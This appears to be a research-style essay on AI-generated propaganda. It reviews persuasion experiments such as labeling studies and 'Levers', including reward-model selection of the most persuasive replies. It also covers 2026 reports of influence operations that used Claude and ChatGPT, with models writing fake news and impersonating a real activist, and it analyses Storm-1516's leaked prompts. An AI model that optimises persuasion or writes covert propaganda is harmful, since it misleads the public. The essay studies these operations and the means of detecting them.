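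Labels on AI text look less promising as a way to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026, first released as a preprint in 2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label, even though nearly 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. The true difference could be as much as about two points in either direction.

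The researchers tested a rather flattering label on messages whose factual errors they had corrected, so a plainer label on a false article might have a larger effect. Covert propagandists are also unlikely to label their own text, so someone else would have to identify it first. A warning that a foreign state was behind an article might have a different effect, but the study didn't test one. To attach such a warning, a platform would need evidence about who runs the account or website, whether or not AI wrote the article.

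## Whether newer models still need human editors

GPT-3 was already dated when the paper appeared. In its May 2024 article on the research, Stanford HAI predicted that a newer model such as GPT-4 would probably write more persuasive propaganda and need less human intervention. For written articles, there is good reason to believe that newer models need less intervention, but not much evidence that their propaganda is more persuasive.

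### Are newer models more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for two to ten turns with a model that argued for one side, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

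Some participants read a 200-word message instead, the closest thing in these experiments to a propaganda article. A message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5, a much larger model, moved it by 6.9. The two messages came from separate experiments, so the difference between them means little. Neither result is far above the 5.8 points for a message from an average-sized model in the American study of model size. These results don't show that articles have become much more persuasive since GPT-3.

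GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in the messages they wrote, and conversation is also where AI has become more persuasive than people. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But a model that is more persuasive in conversation won't necessarily write better propaganda articles, since someone reading an article can't raise objections and get a reply.

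### Who does the editing and curation now?

With GPT-3, a person improved the prompt, discarded articles that missed the point, or kept the best of three. *Levers* automated something close to picking the best output, and improving the prompt took much less work.

They gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moval values. The most effective was offering facts and evidence, which moved opinion 2.3 points further than simply telling the model to be persuasive. They report that prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 27%. A person still had to think of the strategies, but could then reuse the best one in thousands of conversations. Prompt editing therefore takes very little human work per text, whereas a curator has to read every output.

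To replace the curator, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Among open models, which anyone can download and modify, this raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6, a 32% increase. Keeping the best of three had raised GPT-3's gain by 29%, but part of that increase was luck. The reward model, by contrast, had to choose replies before anyone knew how the new participants would react.

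For models from leading AI companies, the reward model added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8, or about 6%. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may be more consistent, which leaves less to choose between. If so, a human curator would also gain less from picking the best of several drafts by a newer model.

Discarding off-point articles would also help less if newer models wrote fewer of them. GPT-3's two off-point articles lowered its average by about two points. If a newer model produced an equally off-point article only once in a hundred, publishing everything unchecked would lower its average by about 0.2 points.

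Better training can also make human help less necessary. *Levers* reports that post-training, meaning any training after a model has learned from its initial large body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The paper estimates that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A propagandist who uses a commercial model benefits from its developer's training without doing any of it.

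The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a newspaper using them would need someone to check the facts. A propagandist may not care whether a claim is true, but might still want a person to catch mistakes that would embarrass the operation or give it away. Percent agreement, measured moments after reading, would not reflect most of the value of that editing.

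None of this directly measures what a human editor adds to a current model, since *Levers* compares models and methods. The closest evidence is still the small, uncertain gain Bai and colleagues found when people chose among GPT-3's messages. In a better test, an editor would revise half of a current model's articles, and new readers would then read both halves.

### Operations exposed in 2026

KQED reported that in 2024, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said the propaganda operations the company had disrupted all mixed human and AI material. He considered distribution their main difficulty.

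Two reports from autumn 2026 show how the mix of human and AI work has changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines". Both companies rate impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The first four operations in the table are from Anthropic's report and the last two are from OpenAI's.

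| Operation | What people did | What the model did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person set up the software | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts in batches | Three |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | Built about 70 sites and set the political slant | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Reviewed content and approved it by committee | Wrote posts and impersonated a real activist in live chats | Two |
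| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Chose topics and talking points | Wrote scripts and posts, and scored staff articles | Four |
| Bogus Bylines | Supplied articles and pitched them under seven false names | Polished the articles, drafted the pitches and wrote comments | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| Dark Clark | Ran a fake think tank with unwitting local staff | Mostly wrote reports to superiors | Five |

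The Bangladeshi operation comes closest to the prediction of less human intervention. One person used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Other software turned the output into audio and video and scheduled it for YouTube. Anthropic describes the process as having "minimal human oversight". It found matching videos on several platforms, which puts the operation in Category Three, but no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

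The French agency produced at least 8,913 articles this way, most of which drew little visible engagement. Its automation also left evidence that its supposedly independent sites were connected. On one day in September 2025, they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

But more human review did not bring a larger audience. The network aligned with the Iranian opposition had correctors, managers and an approval committee, yet Anthropic placed it in Category Two, below the almost automatic Bangladeshi operation. Distribution explains the ratings better. The radio station already had listeners, and Anthropic found that content spread furthest when state media carried it. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT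 Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), operations that got content into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts.

The Bogus Bylines operation's social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. But Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of its articles, and that one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. Some of those outlets presumably had editors who read the articles first, so the operation had to satisfy human reviewers it didn't employ. However, one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication.

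The operation also reversed the division of labour in the GPT-3 experiment, where a person edited the model's input. The operators supplied articles and the model improved the English, so it seems to have replaced a fluent English speaker. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who helped expose DC Weekly, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such authentic-sounding text a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

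The Russians behind Dark Clark had much less need for AI-written text. Much of what their fake think tank published seems to have been original research by people in Latin America who didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to create some forged documents and audio scripts, but these were a minority of the operation's work.

The operators' most successful reported trick needed little text. They said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and after a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. NPR reports that this political response is why OpenAI considers the operation the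 widest-reaching it has found. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning against taking their claims of impact "at face value".

Some propagandists still copy articles rather than write or generate them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's ban on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's expert profiles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

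These cases probably understate the human contribution, because an AI company can see what people type into its model but not whether someone rewrites the output afterwards. The reports also can't show how much anyone's opinion changed. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its influence on public opinion remains in question.

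### What leaked instructions reveal about review

AI companies also can't see operations that run open models on their own computers. The text these operations publish is often the best evidence of whether anyone checked it. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian campaign that spreads invented or distorted news. They used a language model to search for traces of the instructions behind the articles and found them on 50 of the sites.

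The writing model's comments on its task appeared in 115 articles. In another 81, mostly on one site, the model adopted a persona, often an expert with more than 30 years' experience. Another 42 contained stray English. One article included a ten-point checklist confirming that the model had condemned President Macron and written positively about Putin.

Together, these make up 238 articles, or 9% of the total. A careful reviewer would have rejected them or at least removed the offending lines, so the usable share, p, was at most about 91% before any corrections. The operators published the other 9% anyway, which suggests, like the notes left in DC Weekly's articles, that people checked the output lightly or not at all. The count is approximate because Icard and colleagues did not test their detection method against human judgements. Articles without such traces may also have been published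 unread.

Repetition in the articles also suggests that newer models still need human editors. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of articles from the mainstream French press. Goldstein and colleagues expected AI to make propaganda harder to detect by wording each article differently. But if no one compares the articles, a model can repeat itself enough to make detection easier.

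This is better evidence of the operators' standards than of what the best models can do. The researchers' tests support an earlier attribution to Meta's Llama 3, a family of open models first released in 2024, and suggest that models from the French company Mistral were also involved. A stronger model would probably leave fewer such traces, but propagandists who want a model without a company's safeguards may have to use a weaker one, which leaves more for a human reviewer to catch.

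### Changing the subject

Storm-1516 may be able to tolerate sloppy articles because it isn't mainly trying to persuade their readers. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson, discuss their study of 11 false stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases, including the Cartier story that DC Weekly carried. The campaign invents a story, places it online and uses influencers to spread it among people likely to believe it. Linvill thinks the aim is to change what people talk about, which may affect what policymakers think the public believes.

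The researchers tracked stories on X by their unusual word combinations. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before one story appeared, so the researchers could count posts containing both words and see how their share changed. In the week after it launched, each story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

That is a large share for an invented story, but it measures attention, and people who mention Cartier to debunk the claim are counted too. The 11 stories were also well documented, so the average may be higher than for the campaign's less successful inventions.

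Percent agreement would be a poor measure of success for a campaign that aims to get people talking about a story, because a story could dominate a week's discussion while persuading few people. For such a campaign, human effort probably matters much more in inventing a memorable story and finding people to spread it than in editing the article.

### Video and audio

The Cartier story began with a video, and video worries Tomz more than text does. He told Stanford HAI in 2024 that he was "extremely worried about what's coming up with video and audio," and that deepfakes, realistic fake video or audio made with AI, were probably more persuasive than writing and more likely to go viral.

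Propagandists have used these formats. The Bangladeshi operation chose video because its intended audience had limited literacy. The network aligned with the Iranian opposition animated AI-generated faces, gave them Persian voices and presented them as ordinary Iranians. But Anthropic found no evidence that either operation reached a wide audience, and neither case shows whether the videos persuaded more people than articles would have.

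A fair test of Tomz's claim would show the same false story to one group as an article and to another as a video. The test could still miss video's main advantage, because survey participants have to look at the material, while in ordinary life many people who would watch a short clip would never open the article.
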